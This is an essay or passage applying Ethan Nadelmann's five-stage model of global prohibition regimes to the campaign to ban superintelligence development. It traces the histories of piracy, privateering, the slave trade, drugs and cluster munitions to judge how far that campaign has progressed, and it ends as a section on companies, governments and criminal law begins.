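# Nadelmann's five stages of global prohibition regimes and where superintelligence development stands

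## What is a global prohibition regime, and what are its five stages?

A global prohibition regime is a set of international rules and matching national criminal laws that forbid states and private persons almost everywhere from engaging in an activity. Such regimes cover piracy, slavery, drug trafficking, counterfeiting, aircraft hijacking and the killing of endangered animals. Several of these activities were once legal, and governments took part in some of them. In *Global prohibition regimes*, the political scientist Ethan Nadelmann (1990) found that most of these regimes develop through "four or five stages".

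Since 2025, a campaign has asked governments to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks, though bills and treaty drafts define it differently. The closest work to it is frontier AI development, which means building the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), about 68,000 people signed the Statement on Superintelligence in late 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. Nadelmann's stages offer a way to judge how far such a demand has progressed.

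### Nadelmann's question

Nadelmann was an assistant professor at Princeton University when *International Organization* published the article in 1990. He later led the Drug Policy Alliance, an American group that campaigns for drug reform, and is a prominent opponent of the global prohibition on drugs.

Nadelmann saw that specialists in international relations had paid very little attention to how norms emerge and spread between societies. Nearly every society condemns acts such as incest and cannibalism, but he wanted to know why certain prohibitions go further and become global regimes, and why some of those regimes suppress the activities they ban much better than others.

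### Prohibition, regulation and arms control

"Regime" here means a body of shared rules and institutions, not a type of government. Nadelmann's regimes exist in both international law and domestic criminal law, and they apply to private persons as well as states. The law professor Neil Boister explains how the two levels fit together in *Further reflections on the concept of transnational criminal law*. Governments sign a suppression convention, a treaty in which each promises to make certain conduct a crime at home and to cooperate with the others in pursuing offenders. The regime consists of the convention and the national law and practice that result from it. A drug smuggler is therefore tried in a national court under national law. By contrast, an international tribunal can hold individuals directly responsible for genocide and war crimes, as the barrister Clare Montgomery (2004) points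 out in *Tackling Cross Border Crime*.

Regulation permits an activity under set conditions, while a prohibition makes it a crime unless it falls within a narrow exception. Drug control has involved both. The early drug conventions set administrative rules for importing and exporting opiates, cocaine and, from 1925, cannabis, but the Transnational Institute (TNI), a research organisation, notes that they did not criminalise the substances, their users or the growers. The United States and China wanted much stricter measures and walked out of the 1925 negotiations. *Change is Possible*, by Paoli, Greenfield and Reuter, dates the end of regulation as the system's key principle to 1961. That year's convention still makes an exception for medical and scientific use.

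Arms control differs from both in whom it binds. A treaty that caps two countries' nuclear warheads places duties on their governments but not on private persons. Kellman (2001) argued in *The Nonproliferation Review* for making the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction an international crime, partly because the label would mark individual violators as deserving prosecution and so discourage others. Some weapons treaties already come close to Nadelmann's type. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for instance, requires its parties to pass criminal laws against private persons who make such weapons. A draft AI treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would also cover both governments and private persons. Under its first article, each party would refrain from developing artificial superintelligence and would prohibit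 and prevent its development within its borders.

### The stages

Nadelmann found that most global prohibition regimes, including those against piracy, slavery and drug trafficking, follow a common pattern of five stages. *Nadelman* (2008), a set of reading notes on a blog, reproduces his definitions of the stages from pages 494 and 495 of his article. He numbered the stages but didn't name them, so the names legitimacy, redefinition, campaign, criminalisation and residual enforcement are shorthand.

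In stage one, legitimacy, most societies regard the activity as entirely legitimate, but only under certain conditions and with respect to certain groups of people. States are often its main practitioners and backers. An activity can be subject to many rules and still be at this stage. The law may permit it, license it, or forbid it only to particular people. European governments, for example, hanged pirates while they licensed privateers, private captains who robbed enemy ships in wartime. Critics may exist, but they have not yet changed how most societies see the activity or made it awkward for a government to take part.

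Stage two, redefinition, begins when people start to describe the activity as a problem and an evil. Nadelmann mentions international legal scholars, religious groups and "other moral entrepreneurs". The sociologist Howard Becker used the term moral entrepreneurs for people or groups who try to persuade others that an activity is wrong and should be illegal. He distinguished these rule creators from the officials who later enforce the rules. States move more slowly than the critics. Open government involvement gradually loses its legitimacy, but governments may continue discreetly, and the criminal law may hardly change. Nadelmann's definition requires both the new description of the activity and the retreat of governments from it, so stage two is incomplete if many respected critics condemn the activity but governments still sponsor it openly and feel no need to excuse it.

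During stage three, the campaign, proponents of a regime push for all states to suppress and criminalise the activity and for international conventions against it. Governments can join private reformers and apply kinds of pressure that a church or reform society can't. Britain, for example, used its navy and economic sanctions as well as argument against the slave trade. At this point, some countries may have criminalised the activity while others allow it, and a convention may exist only as a draft or an agreement among a few countries. The scope of the demand distinguishes this stage from the others. A group that asks one legislature for a licensing system, or asks companies for voluntary restraint, is asking for much less than Nadelmann describes.

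Stage four, criminalisation, follows only if the campaign succeeds. Criminal law and police now target the activity throughout much of the world, and international institutions and conventions help coordinate the effort. Legislators, police officers and prosecutors take over most of the work from reformers. Governments benefit, according to a passage from Nadelmann that Montgomery quotes, because there are fewer havens where people can commit the crime or flee to, and because cooperation is standardised between governments that have few other policing concerns in common. Governments are also expected to cooperate, and those that refuse do so "at the cost of some international embarrassment".

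A convention is an imperfect sign that a regime has reached stage four. By the mid-nineteenth century the norm against piracy was so widespread that, in Nadelmann's view, governments would have thought a convention unnecessary, and they codified the rule only in the twentieth century. A government may also sign a convention and then fail to pass the laws it requires, or pass them and not enforce them.

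Only some regimes reach stage five, residual enforcement, which is why Nadelmann wrote of "four or five stages". By then the activity is much rarer and persists "only on a small scale and in obscure locations". Police and courts still deal with the remaining cases, and the text of the law may be the same as in stage four. The two stages differ in how much of the activity is left, which can't be judged by counting treaties and statutes. Campaigners against drugs secured far more treaty obligations and national laws than the opponents of piracy or slavery did, but they did not suppress the trade.

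Nadelmann made stage four conditional on the proponents' success, so a campaign can stall at stage three. He derived the five-stage pattern from regimes that had already formed, which makes it a limited guide to campaigns still under way.

### Why such regimes form

Nadelmann gave two main reasons for forming a regime. The practical one is that a country acting alone, or with one other, cannot adequately police an activity that crosses borders. If a state forbids something, the people who do it can move next door, and they can move again if the neighbour signs a treaty. It would take 18,528 bilateral treaties to cover every pair of the 193 members of the United Nations, whereas a single convention can put the same duties on all of them. Montgomery describes offenders as "jurisdiction shopping" and gives the example of Britain's money laundering law, which she considered the most draconian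 in the world in 2004. She thought it was bound to encourage professional launderers to move their business to states less able to deal with it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) makes the same argument about advanced AI. Developers can generally avoid a local prohibition by moving, so most prohibitions on development would have to be international.

The other inducement is moral and emotional. Nadelmann accepted that international regimes tend to reflect the economic and political interests of the strongest states, but added that motives unrelated to political or economic advantage can also create regimes and shape how they develop. These motives include humanitarian sentiment, compassion and individual conscience, but also religious belief, paternalism, fear, prejudice and "the compulsion to proselytize". He thought the regime against slavery showed the power of humanitarian concern more strongly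 than any other. American campaigners for drug prohibition, by contrast, appealed partly to racial stereotypes about immigrant groups. The theory does not imply that a prohibition is wise, or that the harm behind it is as large as its proponents believe.

The two inducements are hard to separate in practice. Boister uses Nadelmann's phrase "transnational hook" for the cross-border element that proponents use to convince other states to join a convention. Yet conventions also cover local acts that have very little effect abroad, because people in other countries object to them morally. *Transnational Criminal Law*, a student law review article by Ebner (2020), goes further. A government with a domestic drug problem has to persuade others that the problem is international trafficking, and Ebner argues that prohibition regimes have themselves helped to create the myth of transnational crime.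 Ebner does not dispute that the crimes occur and do harm, but does dispute that governments built these regimes simply because crime had gone global. If Ebner is right, a government's statement that some activity "knows no borders" may be partly an attempt to persuade, and poor evidence by itself that national policing has failed.

### The part of dominant states

Nadelmann concluded (p. 524) that norms that grow into global prohibition regimes typically target activities that cross borders in some way, and that they usually mirror the criminal laws of the states that have dominated global society. European states dominated first, and the United States took over during the twentieth century, especially after the Second World War.

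In Ebner's account, powerful states carry more weight when governments negotiate a treaty, so they can affect which acts it covers and how it defines them. The other signatories then write those definitions into their own criminal law. Drafters of later treaties generally start from the existing ones, so the original influence persists. Weaker states sign because stronger ones have convinced, induced or sometimes coerced them. In *The global drug prohibition regime*, Sánchez Avilés and Ditrych (2017) similarly attribute drug prohibition to a series of political decisions by a specific group of powerful states.

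Much of this evidence comes from drugs and organised crime, where Washington pushed especially hard, so it may exaggerate how one-sided the process is in other fields. But dominant states also matter for another reason. Nadelmann thought that states which choose not to conform can greatly undermine a regime, since they give offenders somewhere to go. Stronger states have often brought weaker ones into line, but it is much harder to see who could do this to a dominant state that refused.

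### Why some regimes stop at stage four

Political support can get laws passed and conventions signed, but whether the activity then dwindles depends on more than commitment and money. Nadelmann wrote that reaching stage five had come to depend primarily on the nature of the activity and its "susceptibility to criminal justice measures" (p. 486).

Montgomery illustrates this by comparing piracy and slavery with drugs. A navy could stop a pirate or slave ship on the high seas without help from any other government. Slave markets were obvious targets, and employers could replace slaves with other cheap labour. Drug use and production are widespread and hard to detect, and many of the people involved do not accept that they are doing wrong. So an activity is easier to police if it is visible, if it happens at sites the authorities can find, and if the people who profit from it have an acceptable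 substitute.

Any of these properties can change. Nadelmann noted that technological developments can strongly influence both an activity and how easily it can be policed, and in the historical cases they have both helped and hindered prohibition. Armoured fleets with heavy guns made piracy far less attractive. Advances in refining turned coca and opium into more addictive products, which made drug enforcement harder.

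### *Policing the Globe*

Nadelmann returned to the subject in *Policing the Globe* (2006), written with Peter Andreas, a political scientist at Brown University who had studied the US-Mexico border. The global prohibition regime remains a central idea in the book and is the subject of the first chapter after the introduction. That chapter largely uses the cases from the 1990 article: piracy, slavery, prostitution, drugs and endangered species. It also has a section on prohibitions that were new or still emerging. The rest of the book covers the wider history of police cooperation across borders, from its European origins to the years after the September 2001 attacks.

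The main shift is in emphasis. Andreas and Nadelmann argue that international policing primarily reflects the efforts of western powers to export their own definitions of crime, for political and economic gain and to promote their own morals. They call the common view that it is a natural response to the growth of international crime "at best incomplete and at worst misleading". Smith's *Book Review*, in the newsletter *Drug War Chronicle*, describes their account as combining several approaches. Andreas and Nadelmann grant that governments respond to real crime problems, but add power politics, in which strong states impose their preferences on weak ones, and the study of how moral ideas shape those preferences. Moral entrepreneurs still play a leading part, now as "transnational moral entrepreneurs" who work across borders.

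Andreas and Nadelmann expected governments to keep prohibiting drugs even if the regime stayed at stage four and the prohibition did not work, because it has a "symbolic allure" as a way of expressing moral disapproval, whatever its effect on the trade. They thought open defection by any government was highly unlikely in the near future. They did see some erosion, as agreement on marijuana was crumbling and Bolivia's election of Evo Morales, a president friendly to coca growers, might lead to a direct challenge to the 1961 convention.

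## How did piracy, the slave trade and drugs move from one stage to the next?

Nadelmann defined the stages without dates, and they overlap. A government could license an activity, denounce it and hang people for it within the same few decades. The best evidence of when the regimes against piracy, the slave trade and drugs moved to a new stage comes from events that clearly changed what governments did themselves or demanded of others. The three histories also support what Andreas and Nadelmann wrote about powerful states. Britain put the most pressure on other governments over piracy and the slave trade, and the United States did so over drugs.

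### Piracy and privateering

A privateer's licence was called a letter of marque. The captain took each captured ship, or prize, to a port, where a court decided whether the capture was lawful. If it was, the privateer's owners and crew shared the proceeds. *'Even in the remotest corners of the world'* (Kempe, 2010) describes privateers as "legalized" pirates whom European states used to expand overseas from the sixteenth century. French corsairs alone plundered at least 189 vessels between 1536 and 1568.

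Robbery at sea without a licence was already a crime. England had a statute against it from 1536, and lawyers had long followed Cicero in calling pirates the common enemy of all. But governments overlooked attacks that suited them. Henry Morgan sacked Panama in 1671, shortly after England and Spain had made peace in the Americas. The English government arrested him to satisfy Spain, then knighted him in 1674 and sent him back to Jamaica as lieutenant governor.

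This tolerance faded as long-distance trade grew. Policante (2012) treats the suppression of piracy as formative in the early history of the world market. The English government became stricter as its merchants came to depend on safe passage. Around 1700, Parliament allowed colonial courts to try pirates, who had often gone unpunished because the nearest court with the power to try them was in England. In 1701 the government hanged William Kidd, a captain it had commissioned five years earlier to hunt pirates, because he had seized merchant ships himself.

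By the early nineteenth century, governments were campaigning against piracy abroad. In 1819 Britain and France sent a joint mission to the Barbary states of North Africa to demand an end to piracy, and in 1820 the East India Company obtained a treaty in which Arab rulers in the Gulf renounced plunder and piracy for ever. Kempe cautions that governments also called political resistance piracy, so some of the people they suppressed as pirates would not have accepted the label.

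Licensed privateering stayed respectable for much longer. The United States Constitution lets Congress grant letters of marque, and privateers did much of the fighting at sea in the War of Independence. Crawford, a historian at the US Naval History and Heritage Command, finds that Americans were uneasy about the practice from the start. Quakers regarded it as armed robbery and disciplined members who took part or bought captured goods. Benjamin Franklin wanted to abolish it, although he had commissioned three privateers himself while he was the American minister in France. After the War of 1812, peace societies in Massachusetts and Ohio petitioned Congress against it, arguing that it ruined innocent merchants and taught young men to rob.

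The American government tried to end privateering through diplomacy, but not consistently. A treaty with Prussia in 1785 barred both countries from sending privateers against each other. When the treaty came up for renewal in 1797, the secretary of state told the American negotiator, John Quincy Adams, to leave the clause out, because a country with a small navy needed privateers to hurt a maritime enemy. In 1823 Adams, by then secretary of state, proposed to Britain, France and Russia that they give up privateering and also stop their navies from capturing merchant ships. France and Russia were sympathetic but would not agree without Britain, and the talks with Britain failed.

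The decisive step came after the Crimean War. Britain and France had fought Russia without issuing letters of marque, partly to keep American ports and sailors out of Russian privateering. At the peace congress in Paris, seven powers adopted the *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law* of 16 April 1856, usually known as the Paris Declaration. Its first article reads "Privateering is, and remains, abolished". The three other articles protected neutral trade and required blockades to be effective. It bound only the states that acceded to it, and it set no criminal penalties.

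Humanitarian feeling explains only part of this. According to *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'* (2013), the declaration was a package deal in which Britain accepted wider rights for neutral traders in exchange for the end of privateering. Britain had by far the most merchant ships to lose, and American plans for a war with Britain relied heavily on privateers.

The United States stayed out for the same reason. President Franklin Pierce had argued in 1854 that a ban on privateers alone would favour countries with large navies. If both sides in a war gave up privateers, the stronger navy could still seize American merchant ships, while the small American navy could seize few. In 1856 Secretary of State William Marcy therefore offered to sign if the declaration also protected private property from capture by warships. Crawford reports that most countries seemed to favour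 the amendment. Britain resisted it, and President James Buchanan suspended the negotiations in 1857.

In 1861, as the Confederacy prepared to license privateers, the Lincoln administration offered to join the declaration without the amendment, hoping that the other parties would then regard the Confederates as bound too. Britain refused to accept that consequence, and Washington withdrew the offer. Even so, lagen.nu's *Paris Declaration, 1856* records that the United States announced it would respect the declaration's principles during the Civil War, and again in the war with Spain in 1898. It had commissioned no privateers since the War of 1812.

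Almost all other states acceded to the declaration, which hurt privateers even where their own government still allowed them, because they needed ports where they could refit and sell their prizes. *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'* credits the declaration with ending privateering by closing most of the world's ports to them. A convention of 1907 then required any merchant ship converted into a warship to sail under a commissioned officer and naval discipline. The United States refused to sign that as well, because the conference had not adopted its proposal to protect private property at sea. It dropped this condition only in December 1941, when it ordered its submarines to attack all Japanese shipping. Twenty years later it ratified a convention on the high seas whose definition of a warship excludes privateers.

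### The slave trade

European governments chartered and protected slave-trading companies. Charles II gave the Royal African Company a monopoly of English trade with West Africa in 1672, and his brother, the future James II, was its governor. A 1713 treaty gave Britain the contract to supply Spain's American colonies with 4,800 slaves a year for thirty years. Parliament later paid to maintain trading forts on the African coast.

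Quakers were among the earliest organised opponents of the slave trade. A group in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested against slavery in 1688, and in 1761 the Quakers' yearly meeting in London resolved to disown members who traded in slaves. Evangelical Anglicans such as William Wilberforce joined them in the 1780s and took the cause to Parliament. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, describes methods familiar to modern human rights campaigners, including petitions, pamphlets, speaking tours and a boycott of sugar. The Wedgwood pottery firm sold cameos of a kneeling African man in chains, which fashionable women wore in London and Philadelphia.

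The campaign took decades to persuade the government. In 1776 a member of Parliament introduced a bill to ban the trade as contrary to "the laws of God, and the rights of man", but it failed. In 1788 Parliament limited the number of slaves a ship could carry for its size, which made the trade slightly less deadly but left it legal. In 1791 the House of Commons voted down a bill to abolish it. Britain was the largest slave-trading nation throughout this period, and its government fully protected the trade despite many respectable critics.

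Governments began to withdraw from the slave trade at the start of the nineteenth century. Denmark's ban took effect in 1803. Parliament banned British participation in 1807, and an American ban on importing slaves took effect on 1 January 1808, the earliest date the Constitution allowed. The first British penalties were fines and the loss of the ship, which some traders treated as a business cost. Parliament made slave trading a felony in 1811. In 1820 Congress classed it as piracy, a capital crime, though the United States hanged only one man for it, in 1862.

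Britain now had a practical as well as a moral reason to press other governments, because its planters would have to compete with French, Spanish and Portuguese colonies that could still import slaves. When the peace treaty of 1814 allowed France to continue the trade for five years, about 750,000 people in Britain signed petitions in protest. The foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, took the demand to the Congress of Vienna, where eight powers declared in February 1815 that the trade was repugnant to humanity and universal morality. They set no date for ending it and created no means of enforcement. The declaration nonetheless moved the cause into stage three, since a leading government was now asking all the others to act.

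Robert Thorpe, chief judge of the vice-admiralty court at Sierra Leone, enforced Britain's 1807 act against foreign as well as British slave traders (Helfman, 2006, *The Court of Vice Admiralty at Sierra Leone*). But in 1817 a higher court in London ruled, in the case of the French ship *Le Louis*, that the navy had no right to board foreign vessels in peacetime unless a treaty allowed it.

Britain bought and negotiated the right to search foreign ships one country at a time. It paid Portugal £300,000 and Spain £400,000 in connection with agreements to restrict their slave trades, and in 1817 both allowed British warships to search their merchant ships for slaves. The Netherlands followed in 1818. The treaties also set up courts with judges from both countries, which sat in ports such as Freetown and Havana until 1871 and freed nearly 80,000 people. These courts could confiscate a ship but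 could not punish its crew. The crew's own government was supposed to prosecute them but often did not.

States banned the slave trade long before they effectively enforced the bans. Ships took roughly three million more Africans across the Atlantic after 1807. The United States had fought the War of 1812 partly over British searches of its ships, and it did not agree to mutual search until 1862. Slavers of other nations used the American flag as cover. Brazil banned the import of slaves in 1831 but did little to enforce the ban. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and seized slave ships. Brazil passed a stronger law that September and enforced it, and arrivals fell from more than 50,000 in 1849 to about 3,300 in 1851. The trade to Cuba, the last large market, ended in the late 1860s.

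No general convention against the trade existed yet. Seventeen states signed one at Brussels in 1890. It dealt mainly with the trade inside Africa and across the Indian Ocean. The signatories promised to pass criminal laws against slave raiding and trading, and agreed that their navies could search small ships in a zone off East Africa. European governments also used the fight against slavers to justify their conquest of Africa, which was well under way. The Slavery Convention of 1926 defined slavery as the exercise of powers of ownership over a person, and its parties agreed to abolish slavery itself "progressively and as soon as possible".

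### Drugs

Governments were even more deeply involved in opium. *The Historical Foundations of the Narcotic Drug Control Regime* (Buxton, 2008) traces the trade from Portuguese merchants in the sixteenth century to the Dutch and British companies that turned it into a mass market. The British East India Company took control of opium production in Bengal, and exports from India rose from 127 tonnes in 1800 to 6,372 tonnes in 1857. Opium provided 11 per cent of the British administration's revenue in India. It also paid for the tea and silk Britain bought from China, where there was little demand for British manufactured goods.

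Chinese emperors issued decrees against the opium trade in 1729 and 1799, but British merchants smuggled the drug in anyway. When Chinese officials resisted, the British government sent its navy. After two wars between 1839 and 1860, China had ceded Hong Kong, opened more ports and legalised opium. Most societies at this time also accepted the use of such drugs. British grocers sold opium medicines without restriction, and the German company Bayer marketed heroin as a treatment for bronchial complaints.

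Christian campaigners in Britain and India attacked the "trade in misery" for more than thirty years before the United States took an interest. In 1895 a British royal commission set them back by finding that opium problems in India were "comparatively rare and novel", which gave the government grounds to continue the trade. But in 1906 the House of Commons resolved that the Indian opium trade with China was morally indefensible, and the next year Britain, the main exporter, agreed with China to reduce supplies over ten years. British colonies in South-East Asia still kept their own opium monopolies.

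American policy turned toward prohibition in the Philippines, which the United States acquired from Spain in 1898. Spain had left a system of opium shops there, including 190 in Manila. The governor, William Howard Taft, planned to keep them open and spend the revenue on schools. Two missionaries, Bishop Charles Brent and the Reverend Wilbur Crafts, objected and persuaded Washington to order an inquiry. Brent led it, and in 1903 it recommended that the government allow opium only for medical use. Washington accepted this and phased out sales to 12,000 registered users over three years.

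Brent and Crafts then argued that the policy would fail if opium kept coming in from abroad, and urged President Theodore Roosevelt to call an international conference. It met in Shanghai in 1909. Almost all the great powers came, on the understanding that its decisions would not bind their governments. The American delegation wanted prohibition but was in the minority. Britain and the Netherlands would accept regulation, and some delegates expected a ban to create a black market. The United States had no national ban of its own to point to, so Congress barred imports of opium for non-medical purposes that same year.

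A second conference, with power to bind governments, produced the International Opium Convention at The Hague in January 1912. The convention required its parties to confine the manufacture, trade and use of opiates and cocaine to medical needs, but it set no targets and created no body to supervise the parties. Only five countries had ratified it before the First World War disrupted the process. The victors revived the convention in 1919 by making its ratification part of the Versailles peace settlement. Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire, both reluctant supporters, had lost the war and could no longer delay it.

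National drug laws multiplied after the First World War. The Netherlands passed one in 1919, Britain in 1920 and Germany in 1929. Governments used conventions in 1925 and 1931 to build a system of import certificates and estimates of medical need. A 1936 convention was the first to focus on the illegal market, and it called for imprisoning traffickers. The United States refused to join because it thought the terms were too lenient. In 1939, colonial governments still sold opium to smokers in Burma, Malaya, Indochina, Hong Kong and elsewhere. They lost that business when Japan invaded, and in 1943 the United States got Britain, France, the Netherlands and Portugal to promise not to restart it in territories that American forces helped to liberate.

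Paoli and colleagues regard the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 as the turning point from regulation to prohibition. It replaced nine earlier agreements and covered the plants as well as their products. It required producing countries to end non-medical opium within 15 years and coca within 25, and all parties to punish cultivation, sale and possession. A 1971 convention extended controls to drugs such as amphetamines and hallucinogens.

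In 1988, governments closed many of the remaining gaps with a convention on trafficking. It required each party to criminalise acts ranging from production and sale to laundering the proceeds, and added duties on extradition, confiscation of assets and the chemicals used to make drugs. By 2005, 170 states had ratified it and 180 were party to the 1961 convention. In the early 2000s, Levine wrote that every country criminalised the production and sale of cannabis, cocaine and opiates, apart from limited medical uses. Uruguay and Canada have since legalised cannabis, but the statement still holds for heroin and cocaine almost everywhere.

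### Why drugs have not reached stage five

The schedule agreed in 1961 was meant to eliminate non-medical opium and coca by 1989. Koram (2017) says the attempt to create a drug-free world failed, and Buxton wrote in 2008 that cultivation, production and consumption were at a record high. Bentham (1994), in *The global politics of illicit-drug control*, had already observed that trafficking and use grew during the 1980s while international action against them increased, so weak law is a poor explanation for the failure.

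Drugs are much harder to police than piracy or the slave trade, as Montgomery's comparison suggests. A slave ship carried hundreds of captives who wanted to escape, whereas both parties to a drug sale want it to happen and neither is likely to call the police. Drugs are also small and valuable for their weight, growers can move to another valley or country, and chemists can make substitutes. Governments at the first drug conference after the Second World War had to deal with methadone and pethidine, synthetic drugs that the 1931 convention did not cover, and the 1971 convention responded to another wave of new substances.

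Drug prohibition faces a further difficulty because some of the lawful medical supply is diverted to illegal use. League of Nations officials estimated that the world needed about 39 tons of opium- and cocaine-based drugs a year in the late 1920s. They found that licensed factories had exported 100 tons of opiates to unknown destinations between 1925 and 1929. Piracy and the slave trade had no comparable legal industry once governments had banned privateering and slave trading.

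Profits help drug traffickers survive enforcement, and can let them put pressure on a national economy in a way that nineteenth-century pirates could not. Bentham gives the example of Colombia in 1984, when the assassination of Justice Minister Rodrigo Lara Bonilla led the government to enforce its extradition treaty with the United States. Several leading traffickers moved to Panama and took their money with them. Dollars became so scarce in Colombia that their black-market price reached 140 pesos, against an official rate of 100. The price settled after the traffickers released some of their funds to bargain for their own return.

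Specialists disagree about how much of the failure is due to prohibition itself. Buxton blames a system that attacked supply and neglected the reasons people use drugs, and points out that regulation achieved a good deal between the wars. By Buxton's figures, world opium production fell by about 60 per cent between 1907 and 1934, and legal heroin output fell by almost 90 per cent between 1926 and 1931. The heroin figure excludes illegal production, so it cannot show how much consumption fell. Caulkins (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that prohibitions often shrink a market but are expensive to enforce, can make what remains of the market more harmful, and provide criminals with an income. On that view, stage four may have kept drug use lower than a legal market would and still have no path to stage five.

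### Marks of each passage

Three kinds of event recur in these histories: a state stops taking part in the activity and disowns it, a government promotes prohibition abroad, and the main participating states criminalize the activity.

| Passage | Mark | Piracy | Slave trade | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one to two | A state disowns its own part | Privateering: Paris Declaration, 1856 | Denmark, 1803; Britain, 1807; United States, 1808 | United States in the Philippines, after 1903; Britain in China, 1907 |
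| Stage two to three | A government sponsors the cause abroad | Piracy: Anglo-French mission, 1819. Privateering: American proposal, 1823 | Britain at Vienna, 1815 | United States at Shanghai, 1909 |
| Stage three to four | Criminal statutes in the main participating states | England, 1536, and most maritime states long before 1856 | Britain, 1811; United States, 1820; Brazil, 1850 | United States, Netherlands, Britain and Germany, 1914–1929; most others by 1988 |

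The table fits the slave trade best. It fits piracy badly because the marks appear in almost the reverse order. Criminal statutes against unlicensed robbery came first, and most governments gave up licensed robbery, or privateering, three centuries later. Treating piracy and privateering separately removes some of the difficulty, but privateering then lacks the criminal laws expected at stage four. It disappeared because governments stopped issuing licences and closed their ports to privateers.

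National bans on the slave trade also came well before conventions. Britain outlawed the trade 83 years before the Brussels conference, and the Atlantic trade had ended some twenty years before the conference met. As with piracy, the convention came too late to mark stage four. A ban in one or two countries is not enough to mark it either, because the laws that matter most are those of the countries where the activity continues. Britain and the United States had both made slave trading a serious crime by 1820, when Brazil was still importing slaves on a huge scale.

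Even there, a statute can have little effect. Brazil's 1831 law against the slave trade would have met the test on paper nineteen years before the government enforced it. China was the largest market for opium, but its decree of 1729 did not stop British merchants or weaken their government's support for them. A search for laws that mention prohibition would also miss the United States' Harrison Act of 1914, which took the form of a tax because Congress lacked the power to ban drugs directly. The authorities charged people caught without a prescription with tax evasion.

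The state that disowns an activity may have little to lose. The United States gave up a modest opium business in the Philippines and was sponsoring prohibition abroad within six years, while European colonial governments continued to earn large sums from opium. The American example put pressure on those governments, but that did not mean they had changed their minds. A state can also reverse its decision to disown an activity, as the United States did when it decided in 1797 to drop the privateering clause. Britain's retreat from the slave trade lasted because Parliament tightened the law within four years and the navy enforced it.

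## Can the stages be applied to something that does not exist yet?

Nadelmann's stages describe activities, and trying to build superintelligence is an activity even though superintelligence does not exist yet. A government can tolerate, fund or forbid that work before anyone succeeds, so the stages can apply in principle. It is less clear how reliably they indicate which stage the work has reached.

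### A model built from successes

Nadelmann studied regimes that had already formed, so his cases can't show how often a campaign at stage two or three succeeds. Measuring that would require counting the failures too. American temperance campaigners, for example, won a national ban on alcohol in 1920 and tried to spread prohibition abroad, but the United States repealed its ban in 1933 and no global regime followed.

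This is a good reason not to use the stages as a forecast. It matters less if they are used only to describe where an activity stands. A historian can place the British slave trade of 1780 at stage one without relying on the fact that Parliament abolished it in 1807. The numbering can still mislead, because "stage two" suggests that stage three will follow. Nadelmann's evidence doesn't show how likely that is, and the American government's on-and-off opposition to privateering shows that progress through the stages can also reverse.

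### Stages without thresholds

Nadelmann did not say how many societies must accept an activity for it to count as legitimate, or how many countries must criminalise it before stage four begins. Even the wording of stage one varies. In the 1990 article, most societies regard the activity as legitimate under certain conditions. Garcia's *Banning Evil* (2012) gives a stricter summary of the later version by Andreas and Nadelmann, in which any limits on the activity come from political caution or bilateral treaties and moral ideas play no part. The British slave trade in 1788 fits the 1990 wording because the government still protected it, but it fits the stricter wording poorly because Parliament had just limited crowding on slave ships, partly for humanitarian reasons.

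The best remedy is to rely on dated events, as with the historical cases, and to report each one separately. An activity can then show one mark of stage three while lacking most marks of stage two. People may still disagree about the overall placement, but the disagreement will be about how much weight to give known events. Gradual changes, such as a loss of legitimacy, remain a matter of judgement.

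### Stretching the model to cluster munitions

Denise Garcia, a political scientist, applied the five stages to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. Her study is a useful test because governments were the main owners and users of these weapons. A cluster munition is a container that scatters small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians for decades. *Banning Evil* reports that Israel fired as many as four million of the small bombs into Lebanon in the summer of 2006, and that up to a million did not go off.

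For stage one, Garcia points to the lack of restrictions on producing, using or transferring the weapons. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) was meant to limit arms that injure excessively or indiscriminately, but she considers it ineffective against these weapons.

In stage two, the Red Cross, campaign groups and a few diplomats shifted the debate over cluster bombs from military usefulness to civilian victims. Norwegian People's Aid, a charity, studied the M85, a small bomb with a self-destruct mechanism and a reputation for reliability. It failed more often than expected, which weakened the case for improving the weapons instead of banning them. Garcia also cites signs that governments had become embarrassed. NATO said in July 2007 that it would not use cluster bombs in Afghanistan. After Russia and Georgia both used them in 2008, each tried to deny it and to defend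 its conduct on moral grounds.

Norway led the campaign in stage three. When talks under the CCW failed in November 2006, it invited other governments to negotiate a ban outside the United Nations, and 46 states met in Oslo the following February. A coalition of about 200 organisations lobbied alongside them. Garcia's stage four begins with the treaty. At a conference in Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted it. Ninety-four signed it that December, and it came into force in August 2010.

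Her discussion of stage five is mostly about the countries that refused to join. The three biggest producers, the United States, Russia and China, stayed out, and cluster munitions made up about 80 per cent of American artillery ammunition. Some of the countries that joined gave up less. A French military review found that the country's cluster bombs were of limited use and that other munitions could replace them.

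The events Garcia describes don't fit neatly into separate stages. She includes the Oslo conference of February 2007 in each of the first three. She considers stage two complete by 2009, a year after governments adopted the treaty that marks stage four. She also says the Lebanon war was the catalyst for Belgium's national ban, but Belgium passed that ban in March 2006, months before the war began. Some overlap is natural in a process that took less than three years, but if one conference can count as evidence for three stages, the scale isn't precise enough to decide a close case.

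Garcia found the framework "only partly useful". Criminal law is central to Nadelmann's theory, and she thought it was "perhaps still absent" from the new regime. She may have been too cautious, since Article 9 of the convention requires its parties to impose penal sanctions for breaches by people under their jurisdiction. But criminal law did little to bring the ban about. Garcia explained why governments accepted it by drawing on research into international norms and on the laws of war, which already required armies to distinguish civilians from soldiers. Campaigners could therefore argue that cluster bombs broke rules most governments had accepted. Opponents of superintelligence have no body of law that bears so directly on their cause.

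A treaty is also weaker evidence of stage four than Garcia's account suggests. The historical regimes reached stage four when the main participating states had criminal laws against the activity. The largest producers of cluster munitions have no such laws, so by that test the ban is still at stage three, even though its treaty is in force. Garcia predicted in 2012 that no country with moral ambitions was likely to use the weapons again. Russia and Ukraine have used them since 2022, the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania left the convention in 2025.

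### Companies, governments and criminal law

The stages lead towards police and prosecutors pursuing private offenders. A few companies build frontier AI, often with government support, and governments could also build it themselves. Arms control might therefore seem a better comparison than the drug trade.

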